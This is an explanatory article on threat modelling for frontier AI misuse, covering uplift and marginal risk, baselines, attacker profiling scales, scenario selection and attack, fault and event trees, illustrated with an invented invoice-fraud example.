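# Threat modelling for frontier AI misuse: attack pathways, attacker cost and uplift

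## What a misuse threat model contains

Threat modelling for AI misuse means mapping how a malicious person or group could use an AI system to cause harm, and estimating how much the system would help them. It deals mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and with severe harms such as biological attacks or the sabotage of infrastructure. A threat model for a more ordinary crime has the same parts, which are easier to see.

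Suppose a fraudster wants a company to pay an invoice for goods that nobody delivered. He finds out who runs the company and who pays its bills. He writes to the accounts clerk in the chief executive's name, gets the clerk to approve the payment, and moves the money on before the bank can recall it. An AI model helps him with the research and the writing. In a threat model, the fraudster is the attacker, or *threat actor*, whom an analyst describes by skill, money, time, access and intent. The company is the *target*, the steps from his intention to the loss are the *pathway*, and the lost money is the *harm*. The *baseline* is the same fraudster with his usual resources, such as a search engine and a folder of old emails that worked, but without the AI model.

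Police and banks call this crime business email compromise. *Microsoft sees some new wrinkles in invoice-scam emails* (Smalley, 2026) describes a campaign that Microsoft's researchers found in early August. More than a million emails impersonated top executives and told accounts departments to make payments of nearly $50,000. The researchers saw signs of AI assistance in the emails.

### Capability, uplift and risk

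*Capability* is what a model can do. Evaluators measure it with tests, such as asking a model for a hundred business emails and counting how many a panel finds convincing. *Uplift* is the change in what an attacker can achieve, or in what it costs him, when he adds the model to the baseline. *Risk* covers what harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. *Marginal risk* is the expected harm that the AI system adds to the baseline. People often infer marginal risk directly from capability, and the fraud case shows why this is a mistake.

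Suppose, with invented figures, that clerks believe 20% of the emails the fraudster writes himself. Of the clerks who believe him, 10% pay without phoning the chief executive to check, and in half of those cases the money gets away before the bank acts. Each attempt then has a 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1% chance of success. A model that doubles the share of believable emails to 40% raises that chance to 2%. A model whose emails were always believed would get full marks on the test, but the fraudster would still succeed in only 1.00 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 5% of his attempts, because the phone call and the bank would stop the other 95%. These steps are the *bottlenecks* of the pathway, and better prose does not help the fraudster get past them. If the company made the phone call compulsory and the share of clerks who skip it fell to 1%, his success rate even with the perfect model would drop to 0.5%, while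 the model's test score would stay the same.

Language models may have made phishing emails (deceptive messages sent to obtain money or passwords) easier to write without removing what limited phishers. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) points out that models could write fluent phishing emails from late 2022, yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that counts attacks saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free internet domains. If losing free domains hurt phishers that much, writing was probably not what had been holding them back. The paper also cites Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose so that only the most gullible reply, in which case a test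 of fluency would measure the wrong skill. It cautions, however, that slow adoption of language models would also keep the numbers flat for a while.

Later figures fit slow adoption better than no adoption. The FBI's annual report for 2025 had a section on AI for the first time, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* gives the section's totals as 22,364 complaints and nearly $893 million in losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI attributed more than $30 million of business email compromise losses to AI-generated emails and cloned voices. That is about 1% of the $3 billion that the FBI's complaint centre, IC3, counted in losses from that crime. The FBI warned that the attributed amount could be too low because many victims cannot tell that AI was involved. The amount also does not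 measure uplift, because it includes money that some of those fraudsters would have taken anyway with emails they wrote themselves.

A model can also get a modest score and still pose a large risk. If it writes no better than the fraudster but lets him write to ten times as many companies, it multiplies his takings by about ten, provided the other steps scale equally. An evaluator who scores one email at a time would miss this increase. Lukošiūtė and Swanda count such scaling among the main reasons attackers would adopt an AI tool, along with lower costs, lower skill requirements and a better chance of evading defences.

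### Two ways to state uplift

Let *p₀* be the attacker's chance of success at the baseline and *p₁* the chance with the AI system. An analyst can state uplift as a difference, *p₁* − *p₀*, or as a ratio, *p₁*/*p₀*. Rises from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% both have a ratio of 2, but their differences are 1 and 40 percentage points. Over a thousand attempts, the first rise produces 10 extra successes and the second 400.

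The ratio and the difference are both valid measures. The ratio is useful where the model affects a single step, because it stays the same when other steps change. The compulsory phone call cuts the fraudster's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% without the model and from 2% to 0.2% with it. The ratio is still two, but the difference shrinks from one percentage point to a tenth of a point. The number of extra victims depends on the difference, which a headline such as "the model doubles the success rate" leaves out. The ratio is also undefined for an attacker whose baseline chance is zero, and that attacker may matter most. Even a small difference can be serious, such as one percentage point on an attack that would kill thousands of people.

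Savings in effort can be stated in the same two forms. If research on a target takes the fraudster ten hours alone and two with the model (again, invented figures), the model saves him eight hours, or four fifths of the time. Uplift always depends on the attacker. A beginner with poor English gains more from a model that writes fluently than does a professional gang that already employs a fluent writer. Analysts therefore sort attackers by ability, for instance on a five-level scale of operational capacity in cyber work.

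### Without the model, but with what?

All of this depends on *p₀*, which depends on what we assume the attacker would have without the model. The table gives invented figures for the fraudster, whose chance of success with a new model is 2% in every case.

| What he has without the new model | Chance without it | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools at all | 0.2% | 1.8 points | 10 |
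| Internet search and old templates | 1.0% | 1.0 point | 2 |
| An older AI model | 1.6% | 0.4 points | 1.25 |
| A free open-weight model | 1.9% | 0.1 points | 1.05 |

The same model can give a tenfold uplift for the same crime or almost none, depending on the baseline. The top row is unrealistic because every fraudster has the internet. The internet row is the right baseline for asking whether AI in general has made fraud easier. A developer deciding whether to replace an older model with a new one needs the row for the older model. The bottom row helps the developer judge what withholding the new model would achieve when attackers can download an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters are public and which anyone with suitable hardware can run.

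Biology provided an early example of why a misuse threat model needs a baseline. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reviewed studies in which people used language models to plan a hypothetical attack. A 2023 study with no comparison group suggested that the models would make dangerous agents widely accessible. Later uplift trials compared a model plus the internet with the internet alone and found no statistically significant gain. Those trials tested models from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot settle the matter for current ones.

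Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this point into a general demand. Their subject was open-weight models, and they argued that the risk worth debating is the marginal one, the risk beyond what closed models or older technology such as web search already create. An analyst who follows their framework goes through six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
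2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give the evidence that open models add risk on top of that.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues compared seven published misuse analyses with this list and found six incomplete. They concluded that those six could not by themselves establish an added risk, not that they were mistaken. They also tried the list on two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, since attackers and defenders had long had tools for it. That judgement describes early 2024 and assumes that defenders keep better access to the best tools. The second case was sexual images of real people made without consent, where they judged the marginal risk considerable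 because open models let non-experts produce such images of specific individuals and defences looked weak. An assessment of marginal risk can therefore find that a model adds substantial risk.

The framework has limits, several of which Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only known kinds of misuse and provides no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of a release. The baseline also changes as new models are released. If each new model raises a fraudster's chance of success by a tenth relative to its predecessor, no single release looks alarming, but seven in a row nearly double it (1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95). Similarly, several developers releasing similar models could each use the others' products as the baseline and find a marginal risk close to zero. A fixed reference point, such as the tools attackers had in a given year, guards against this and should be used alongside the moving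 baseline.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. It also states that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm an open-weight model will do later, because users can remove its safeguards through further training.

### What can happen, how likely, how bad

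The definition of risk that most of this work relies on comes from outside AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to analyse a risk is to answer three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each possible course of events is a scenario *sᵢ* with a probability *pᵢ* and a measure of damage *xᵢ*, and the risk is the whole list:

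*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, …, *N*

They distinguished risk from *hazard*, which is only a source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner. A model's capability is a hazard in this sense.

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" and preferred "probability *and* consequence". Suppose a company faces either a 2% chance of losing $50,000 or a 0.02% chance of losing $5 million. The expected loss is $1,000 in both cases, but a company that can absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger. They proposed ordering the scenarios by damage and finding, for each level of damage, the probability of losing at least that much. These probabilities form a *risk curve*, and the expected loss is only its average. Marginal risk is a difference between two expected losses, so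 it has the same weakness. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) multiplies how often attackers start an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the resulting harm, but it carries the uncertainty in each factor through the calculation. It can therefore give the probability that annual damage exceeds a given sum, which is a point on a risk curve.

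Any such list is incomplete. Critics of nuclear risk studies worried about accidents nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list and estimating its probability from whatever evidence there is. They also noted that every alternative course of action has the same gap. Both replies are fair, but the "other" category matters more for misuse than for reactors, because attackers may deliberately look for pathways that the list missed.

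That difference explains why the field borrows from two disciplines. The idea of an adversary comes from security engineering. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* lists four questions for anyone building a system: what the system is, how it could go wrong, how its builders will respond, and whether their response was good enough. Tufts University credits the questions to a book by the security specialist Adam Shostack.

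Nuclear safety contributed numerical risk estimates, and its history shows the danger of trusting them too much. *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian Thomas Wellock, describes how a team under Norman Rasmussen adopted fault trees, diagrams of how equipment failures combine, from NASA and aircraft makers. In 1975 the team published very low probabilities for a reactor meltdown, with far more confidence than the data justified. An outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations indefensible, and the commission disowned the executive summary. The Three Mile Island accident happened two months later. The study had named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk, and both played a part in the accident. The scenarios had held up better than the confidence in the figures, and regulators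 gradually returned to the method.

### Why developers need threat models

Frontier developers have a practical reason to do all this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published safety policies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The policies centre on *capability thresholds*, the levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, for instance, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks, and it also requires safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical".

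These thresholds measure what a model can do, and Murray and colleagues object that capability is only the source of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says thresholds for risk itself would be more direct, but developers find them hard to apply because future risks are so uncertain. To connect a capability threshold to risk, someone must argue that a model at that level would help a particular kind of attacker through a real bottleneck, by more than his existing tools do, towards a harm of a certain size. If the threshold is too low, safeguards burden honest users who want help with a business email, and if it is too high, safeguards are introduced after fraudsters have already begun to benefit from the model.

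In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, after rating earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. The company's framework separately uses threat models that take safeguards into account to judge whether such capabilities could lead to severe harm.

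## Choosing scenarios and describing the attackers

To argue that a model would help a particular kind of attacker, an analyst first has to choose the attacker and the attack. Five levels of attacker, four groups of targets and seven kinds of cyberattack already make 5 × 4 × 7 = 140 combinations, without counting differences in the size of the target. An analyst can model only a handful of these in detail, and the choice matters a good deal because a threat model cannot produce findings about scenarios it leaves out.

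### From 140 combinations to nine scenarios

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), a team led by the non-profit SaferAI, considered categorising cyberattacks by attacker, target, method, intent and the strength of the target's defences. They kept the first three, reasoning that defences follow from the target, and intent follows from the attacker and the method.

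The team classified attackers on the OC1 to OC5 scale of operational capacity. They merged the American and British governments' lists of critical sectors into four groups of targets. They first took attack methods from seven categories in a Google DeepMind study of attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, but these categories proved too narrow. Phishing, for instance, is only one step of an attack. The team then worked with cybersecurity experts to define whole attacks, such as ransomware (locking a victim's data and demanding payment) and business email compromise.

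They then combined attackers with targets, combined those pairs with methods, and applied four filters. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past. They removed unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to noticeably change how successful attacks are, how many occur or which victims are chosen. Finally, they dropped near-duplicates, which left nine scenarios.

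| | Scenario | Attacker | Target | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phishing | OC1 | Data-rich business | Deception, business email compromise |
| 2 | Data breach | OC2 | Data-rich business | Bought passwords, theft and extortion |
| 3 | Sale of access to other criminals | OC2 | Data-rich business | Phishing, password-stealing software |
| 4 | Denial of service | OC3 | Data-rich business | Flooding a service with traffic |
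| 5 | Ransomware | OC3 | Small enterprise | Break-in, double extortion |
| 6 | Ransomware | OC3 | Large enterprise | Break-in, double extortion |
| 7 | Sabotage | OC4 | Small infrastructure facility | From office network to control systems |
| 8 | Sabotage | OC4 | Large infrastructure facility | From office network to control systems |
| 9 | Espionage | OC5 | Government, defence or communications | Malware and data theft |

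Scenarios 5 and 6 have the same attacker and method and differ only in the size of the target, as do scenarios 7 and 8. Murray and colleagues paired them to find out whether AI lets attackers take on larger and better-defended victims. Suppose, with invented figures, that a ransomware gang succeeds against 10% of small firms, which pay $100,000 each, and 1% of large firms, which pay $800,000. An attempt on a small firm brings in $10,000 on average and an attempt on a large one $8,000, so the gang stays with small firms. If an AI model raises the success rates to 12% and 4%, the averages become $12,000 and $32,000, and the gang has good reason to switch to large firms. An analysis of small firms alone would show a modest uplift but not the change of target.

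The filters also have drawbacks. Favouring common attacks weights the list towards past attacks. The realism filter excludes the hobbyist who attacks a power station, but a capable model could make the most difference to this kind of attacker, whose baseline chance of success is close to zero. The uplift filter selects scenarios where the team expected AI to help, so the nine scenarios are not a representative sample of cybercrime. If AI turns out to raise the risk in most of them, this selection will be part of the reason. Six of the nine concern data-rich businesses, and none covers the fourth group of targets, transport and emergency services.

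### What the OC scale grades

The five levels come from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, on how to protect the trained parameters of AI models from thieves. They are:

- **OC1:** amateur attempts. These include the work of many hobbyists, but also completely untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers.
- **OC2:** opportunistic professional efforts, for example by one proficient person with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and his own equipment.
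- **OC3:** operations by criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- **OC4:** standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies. The most capable countries can run more than 100 of these a year.
- **OC5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions.

The scale grades operations rather than the people who run them. A skilled hacker who sends the same crude attack to everyone is running an OC1 operation, and one intelligence agency can run both OC4 and OC5 operations. Murray and colleagues needed attackers for their scenarios, so they defined an OC3 actor as one whose operations reach OC3 at most. This convention is workable, but much of what an OC3 actor does may fall below OC3.

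RAND also built the scale for defenders, and put insiders and outside gangs together in OC3 because they cost about the same to defend against. This grouping is awkward for modelling misuse, because an employee who already has a password needs different help from an AI model than a gang that has to break in.

The scale is of little use outside cyber, because someone with little hacking ability can still be dangerous in a laboratory. Google DeepMind noted in its 2025 safety policy that the attackers likely to gain most from AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons have low to medium resources and are unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat of stealing its models.

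### Describing attackers by their resources

Developers have mostly described attackers loosely. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the wording that twelve developers used in their safety policies as of April 2026. The coding company Magic was unusually specific. It worried about someone with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others wrote of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attackers in either the CBRN or the cyber domain. Two companies can therefore appear to test for the same risk while having quite different attackers in mind.

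Zhang's remedy is a grid of six attributes, which he proposed in a master's project submitted to Tsinghua University in June 2026. The grid is meant mainly for developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model if they misjudge who might use it.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Writes prompts in existing products | Achieves what experts thought impossible |
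| Knowledge of the field | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One to four people who share all tasks | Institution of 100 or more |
| Equipment and access | What anyone can get | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Zhang built the taxonomy using a standard method. He first decided that the attributes should capture the capacities that help an adversary cause harm with AI. He drew them from earlier work on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, including RAND's scale, and then divided each into four or five tiers, 29 in all. For money, he relied mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which fell below his $50,000 threshold. For time, he combined the planning periods of 272 American terrorism cases with figures on how long hackers stay inside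 a network before anyone notices them. He acknowledges that these two sources measure different phases of an attack.

Zhang judged the finished grid himself, using the method's list of conditions. A better test would be whether two analysts place the same attacker in the same tiers, and his examples give some reason to doubt that they would. One example is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone in a shared university laboratory, with little money and several months available. Zhang puts this person in the second tier for AI skill, which is for people who run their own models, but his description fits the first tier because the person has little experience beyond consumer chatbots.

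The example shows how an attacker's profile changes an evaluation. The microbiologist already knows the field, so a quiz on biological facts would measure help that he does not need. Zhang suggests testing whether the model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with doctoral-level expertise instead of undergraduates. His second example is a gang of five with rented infrastructure, moderate funds and about a week. For the gang, he would run several sessions and measure whether the model speeds up research on targets and lowers the expertise needed. Describing both attackers as "moderately capable" would hide the differences that lead to these separate tests.

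The attacker's profile also determines other choices in the evaluation. If the attacker can alter a model's parameters, the evaluators should alter them too. If he has a large budget, a low-budget test will understate what he can do. As evidence, Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded more often at cyber tasks when they could generate more text. Zhang wants developers to publish the profile before they run the evaluation, as medical researchers register a trial, so that they cannot choose the attacker to suit the result.

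The grid has no row for intent or risk tolerance because Zhang set out to classify capacities, but both matter. Our invoice fraudster wants to spend the money, so he has to avoid arrest and may hesitate to plan the crime on an AI account in his own name. An attacker who does not expect to survive has less reason to hesitate, so a safeguard that identifies users will deter him less. Intent also determines which harms an attacker wants to cause. A ransomware gang, for example, needs victims who can still pay. Zhang's written examples do mention ideology and financial gain, which suggests that a usable profile needs to include motive.

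The grid also doesn't narrow down the scenarios. Its tiers allow 5⁵ × 4 = 12,500 different profiles, so an analyst still needs filters like SaferAI's, or a different starting point.

### Working backwards from the harm

In the April 2026 version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome rather than an attacker. It then looks for threat scenarios that could bring about that outcome, lists the capabilities a model would need, and tests for them. One outcome is large-scale financial loss through scams. The scenario behind it is a scam operation that automates finding victims, messaging them and moving funds at much lower cost than is possible today. The capabilities needed include managing tens of thousands of convincing accounts. Meta describes attackers only in the threat scenarios or in the definition of an outcome, as with its separate chemical and biological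 outcomes for low- and moderate-skill actors and for high-skill actors.

Meta argues that outcomes are more stable than model capabilities, which change with every generation. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) similarly describes industry practice as moving from broad catastrophic contexts to specific outcomes.

An outcome must meet four criteria to enter Meta's list. It must have a plausible causal pathway that testers can simulate, and the harm must be catastrophic. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that nobody could currently cause it at that scale, at that cost or with that attacker's means without general-purpose AI. Finally, it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. The "net new" criterion is a strength because it builds a baseline into the choice of scenario. But the list leaves out harms that build up gradually or that people can partly repair, which Meta handles through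 other processes. A model that made ordinary invoice fraud somewhat more common would probably not qualify, even if the total losses were large.

The larger weakness of starting from outcomes is that somebody has to think of them first. Meta admits that it cannot anticipate every scenario. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies before Meta's current version appeared, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores cover only written commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise. Analysts who start from attackers tend to assume that known groups will keep their known habits. They are more likely to notice frequent, moderate harms, though, while analysts who start from outcomes are more likely to notice a rare disaster that no known group has attempted.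 It makes sense to do both and see which scenarios only one approach finds.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, starts from neither. He sorts six broad risks by seven questions:

- **Intent:** is the harm deliberate?
- **Competency:** does it come from a model's ability or its failure?
- **Entity:** do humans or AI systems cause it?
- **Polarity:** is one agent involved or several?
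- **Linearity:** does the harm follow a direct path or emerge from feedback?
- **Reach:** does it stay with those involved or spill over to others?
- **Order:** is it a direct effect or a consequence of one?

Chin matches general countermeasures to the answers, such as customer identity checks for deliberate harm, and separately draws a sample pathway for each risk. The method works well for separating misuse from other risks, such as the environmental harm of data centres, but it barely distinguishes one kind of misuse from another. CBRN attacks and cyberattacks get the same answer to six of the seven questions and differ only on the entity, which is human for CBRN and variable for cyber. Some answers are also hard to accept. For example, Chin classes the reach of CBRN harm as internal to those involved, which does not fit an epidemic. His historical example is the anthrax letters of 2001,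 which killed five people and whose sender had access to highly sophisticated laboratory equipment. The seven questions do not cover this access, although it made the attack possible.

### Who gains most from a model

Analysts have to decide how to divide their attention between beginners and capable groups. The usual argument for focusing on beginners is that they have the most to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews the evidence in biology. In one 2026 study, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. But in a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks, although they made modest progress on intermediate steps. Models may therefore help novices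 much more with the computer-based parts of an attack pathway than with the laboratory work.

Complete beginners may not gain the most, even in relative terms. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training could gain more, because they ask more precise questions and can tell when an answer is wrong. Experts may also benefit. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists who answered questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. This was a written test, so it does not show that the model would improve an expert's experiments.

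Chan and colleagues expect state programmes and groups with similar resources to see a smaller relative gain, because they are already capable, but possibly a larger absolute one, because they have the specialists, data and equipment to turn a modest improvement into results. This reasoning is based on the groups' resources, and a trial with novices cannot test it. In cyber, Murray and colleagues' estimates show no consistent tendency for AI to help either weak or strong attackers more.

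A calculation with invented figures shows how both claims can be true. Suppose a model quadruples a beginner's chance of success, from 0.1% to 0.4%, and raises a capable group's by a quarter, from 20% to 25%. If a beginner's success costs the victims $10,000 and the group's costs them $1 million, the model adds 0.003 × $10,000 = $30 of expected harm to each of the beginner's attempts and 0.05 × $1 million = $50,000 to each of the group's. Beginners would add more harm in total only if they made more than about 1,700 attempts for every one by such a group. That is easy to imagine for some kinds of fraud, but much harder for attacks that need a laboratory.

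## Attack trees and the cheapest route to a goal

Once analysts have chosen an attacker and a harm, they have to work out how the attacker could cause it. There are usually several routes, and the attacker needs only one. An *attack tree* is a diagram that shows the routes side by side, with the steps each one requires. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) popularised the method with the example of breaking into a safe.

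The goal, an open safe, goes at the top of the diagram, at the *root*. The ways to achieve it go below the root. The thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination, or install the safe badly so that he can open it later. Analysts split these into smaller subgoals until they reach steps simple enough to estimate, which are the *leaves*. The attacker needs only one of the subgoals at an OR node, but all of them at an AND node. For instance, a thief who wants to overhear the combination has to listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination aloud.

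Schneier assigns a cost to each leaf and uses these to calculate the cost of every node above. An AND node costs the sum of its children's costs, while an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, since an attacker trying to save money would choose that one. The cost at the root is the cost of the cheapest attack.

### A fraudulent payment

The invoice fraud from the first section makes a small tree. All its figures are invented.

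- Goal: a fraudulent payment (OR)
  - Route A, a forged request (AND): research $400, messages $600, receiving the money $1,000
  - Route B, a request from a real mailbox (AND): mailbox access $3,000, study of the correspondence $500, receiving the money $1,000
  - Route C: bribing an employee, $10,000 in all

The cheapest attack costs min(2,000, 4,500, 10,000) = $2,000, so the fraudster forges a request.

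Suppose the fraudster gets an AI model that cuts the cost of research, messages and studying correspondence by 90%, and the cost of mailbox access by half. The model doesn't help him receive the money or bribe anyone. The company later adds a check on payment requests from outside its mail system, which costs him $5,000 to get past.

| Route | Without AI | With AI | With AI and the payment check |
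|---|---|---|---|
| A, forged request | $2,000 | $1,100 | $6,100 |
| B, real mailbox | $4,500 | $2,550 | $2,550 |
| C, bribery | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cheapest | $2,000 | $1,100 | $2,550 |

The forged request becomes 45% cheaper, not 90%, because receiving the money still costs $1,000.

The payment check adds $5,000 to the cost of the forged request but only $1,450 to the cost of the cheapest attack, because the fraudster switches to the mailbox. The other $3,550 has no effect until the company also makes its mailboxes harder to break into. A measure that instead added $1,500 to the cost of receiving the money would do slightly better than the check, because both routes need that step. The forged request would then cost $2,600 and the mailbox route $4,050.

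In Schneier's example of a safe, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays this person enough to raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, the cheapest such attack rises only to $60,000, because the thief can hire thugs to threaten that person instead.

The check also raises the uplift. The amount the model saves the fraudster on the cheapest attack rises from $900 to $4,500 − $2,550 = $1,950, because the check pushes him towards a route where the model saves him more money.

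### Rules for other values

Analysts can draw the same attacks as different trees. The forged request and the mailbox route both end with receiving the money, so an analyst could put that step under an AND node, alongside an OR node for the two ways of making the request. The cost would still be 1,000 + min(1,000, 3,500) = $2,000.

Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, showed when such agreement is guaranteed. They treat a tree simply as a set of attacks, each a collection of leaves that together achieve the goal. Two trees with the same attacks should get the same value, and for cost they do, because addition distributes over the minimum: *x* + min(*y*, *z*) = min(*x* + *y*, *x* + *z*). They showed that the leaf-to-root calculation is sound for any pair of rules with this property, provided the order and grouping of the subgoals don't affect the result.

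Some sensible-looking rules give different answers for equivalent trees. Suppose the company wants to know the cost of stopping both the forged request and the mailbox route. It could block the receipt of the money for $3,000, forged requests for $5,000 or mailbox break-ins for $4,000. If an analyst adds up the cheapest block for each route, the total is $3,000 + $3,000 = $6,000. On the redrawn tree, the same rules give min($3,000, $5,000 + $4,000) = $3,000, which is correct because the company has to block the receipt of the money only once.

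The table lists rules for the most common values. Most of these rules appear in Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga (2022), *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*.

| Value at the root | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Minimum | Sum |
| Time of the fastest attack, one step after another | Minimum | Sum |
| Time of the fastest attack, all steps at once | Minimum | Maximum |
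| Lowest skill that suffices | Minimum | Maximum |
| Damage of the most harmful attack | Maximum | Sum |
| Chance of the likeliest single attack | Maximum | Product |
| Chance of success if the attacker tries every branch | 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*) | Product |

Unlike cost, the skill a route requires depends only on its hardest step. A model that makes all the other steps easier therefore saves the attacker money without letting a less skilled person succeed. If the model then makes the hardest step easier too, the route may suddenly open to many more people, and an analyst who tracked only costs would miss this.

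Which of the two probability rules applies depends on whether the attacker picks one route or tries them all. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the forged request succeeds 6% of the time, the mailbox route 10% and bribery 15%. A fraudster who picks one route has at best a 15% chance. If he tries all three, and they succeed or fail independently, his chance is 1 − 0.94 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 28%.

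That calculation is slightly wrong for our tree, because two of the routes share a step. *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees* (Jürgenson and Willemson, 2008) gives an example with this structure, in which the attacker needs either of two alternative steps plus a final step, and each of the three steps has an 80% chance of success. If he tries both alternatives, at least one works with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.768. An analyst who treated this as two independent routes, each with a 0.64 chance of success, would get 1 − 0.36² ≈ 0.870, which is too high because it counts two independent attempts at the final step when the attacker makes only one.

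Analysts therefore have to choose what to measure at each leaf of an attack tree. Murray and colleagues put more weight on the likelihood of each step than on its cost, because they think likelihood may apply more universally across kinds of risk. Cost is easier to add up, but it isn't enough on its own to estimate how often an attack would work.

### Defences, failures and first events

In a plain attack tree, the payment check appears only as a larger number on route A. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues, 2012) gives defences their own nodes. An attack can have a countermeasure, which can have a counterattack, and so on. In its data-centre example, attackers guess passwords that are ordinary words, so the company requires stronger passwords. Employees then write these down, and an intruder can find the note.

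In the fraud tree, the payment check becomes a defence under the forged request, and the $5,000 becomes the cost of a counterattack. Drawing the check this way prompts analysts to ask whether the AI model helps with the counterattack too, which they could miss if the tree showed only the larger cost. If the model cut the $5,000 by 90%, the forged request would cost $1,100 + $500 = $1,600 and would again be the cheapest attack.

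Attack trees are adapted from *fault trees*, the diagrams used in the 1975 reactor study. Engineers start from a failure, such as damage to a reactor core, and work backwards to the faults and human errors that could combine to cause it. The study was the first to use fault trees on a large scale, together with event trees, according to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*. For the company in our example, the failure is a payment that nobody recovers. It happens if the clerk believes the request AND nobody phones the chief executive AND the bank acts too late. The call might not happen because, for example, the clerk is in a hurry OR the phone list is out of date.

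A *minimal cut set* is a combination of faults that causes the failure and contains no unnecessary fault. The company has two such sets, which both include a believed request and a slow bank. The third fault is a hurried clerk in one set and an out-of-date list in the other. To rule out the failure, the company must remove at least one fault from every set, and a faster bank would remove one from both. The counterpart in an attack tree is a minimal attack, which has no unnecessary steps. The fraud tree has three minimal attacks, one for each route.

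*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests that analysts prioritise minimal cut sets when they quantify and reduce risks. Analysts still have to decide which set to tackle first. For independent machine faults, smaller sets are often more likely, because each extra fault lowers the probability that they all occur. For attacks, the number of steps is a poor guide to likelihood. Bribery takes only one step in our tree but is by far the most expensive route.

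An *event tree* runs in the other direction, forwards from a first event. Suppose that 1,000 forged emails reach clerks like the one in the first section, with the same invented percentages:

- In 800 cases the clerk doesn't believe the email.
- In 180 he believes it, but a phone call exposes it.
- In 10 he pays, and the bank recovers the money.
- In 10 he pays, and the money is gone.

The first 990 emails all failed from the fraudster's point of view, and an attack tree would not distinguish between them. The company has good reason to distinguish them, because the 10 recovered payments were near misses. Touzet and colleagues note that engineers typically combine the two kinds of tree, using an event tree for the sequence and fault trees for the chance that a particular barrier fails. A *bow-tie* diagram shows both together, with the causes of a critical event on the left and its consequences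 on the right.

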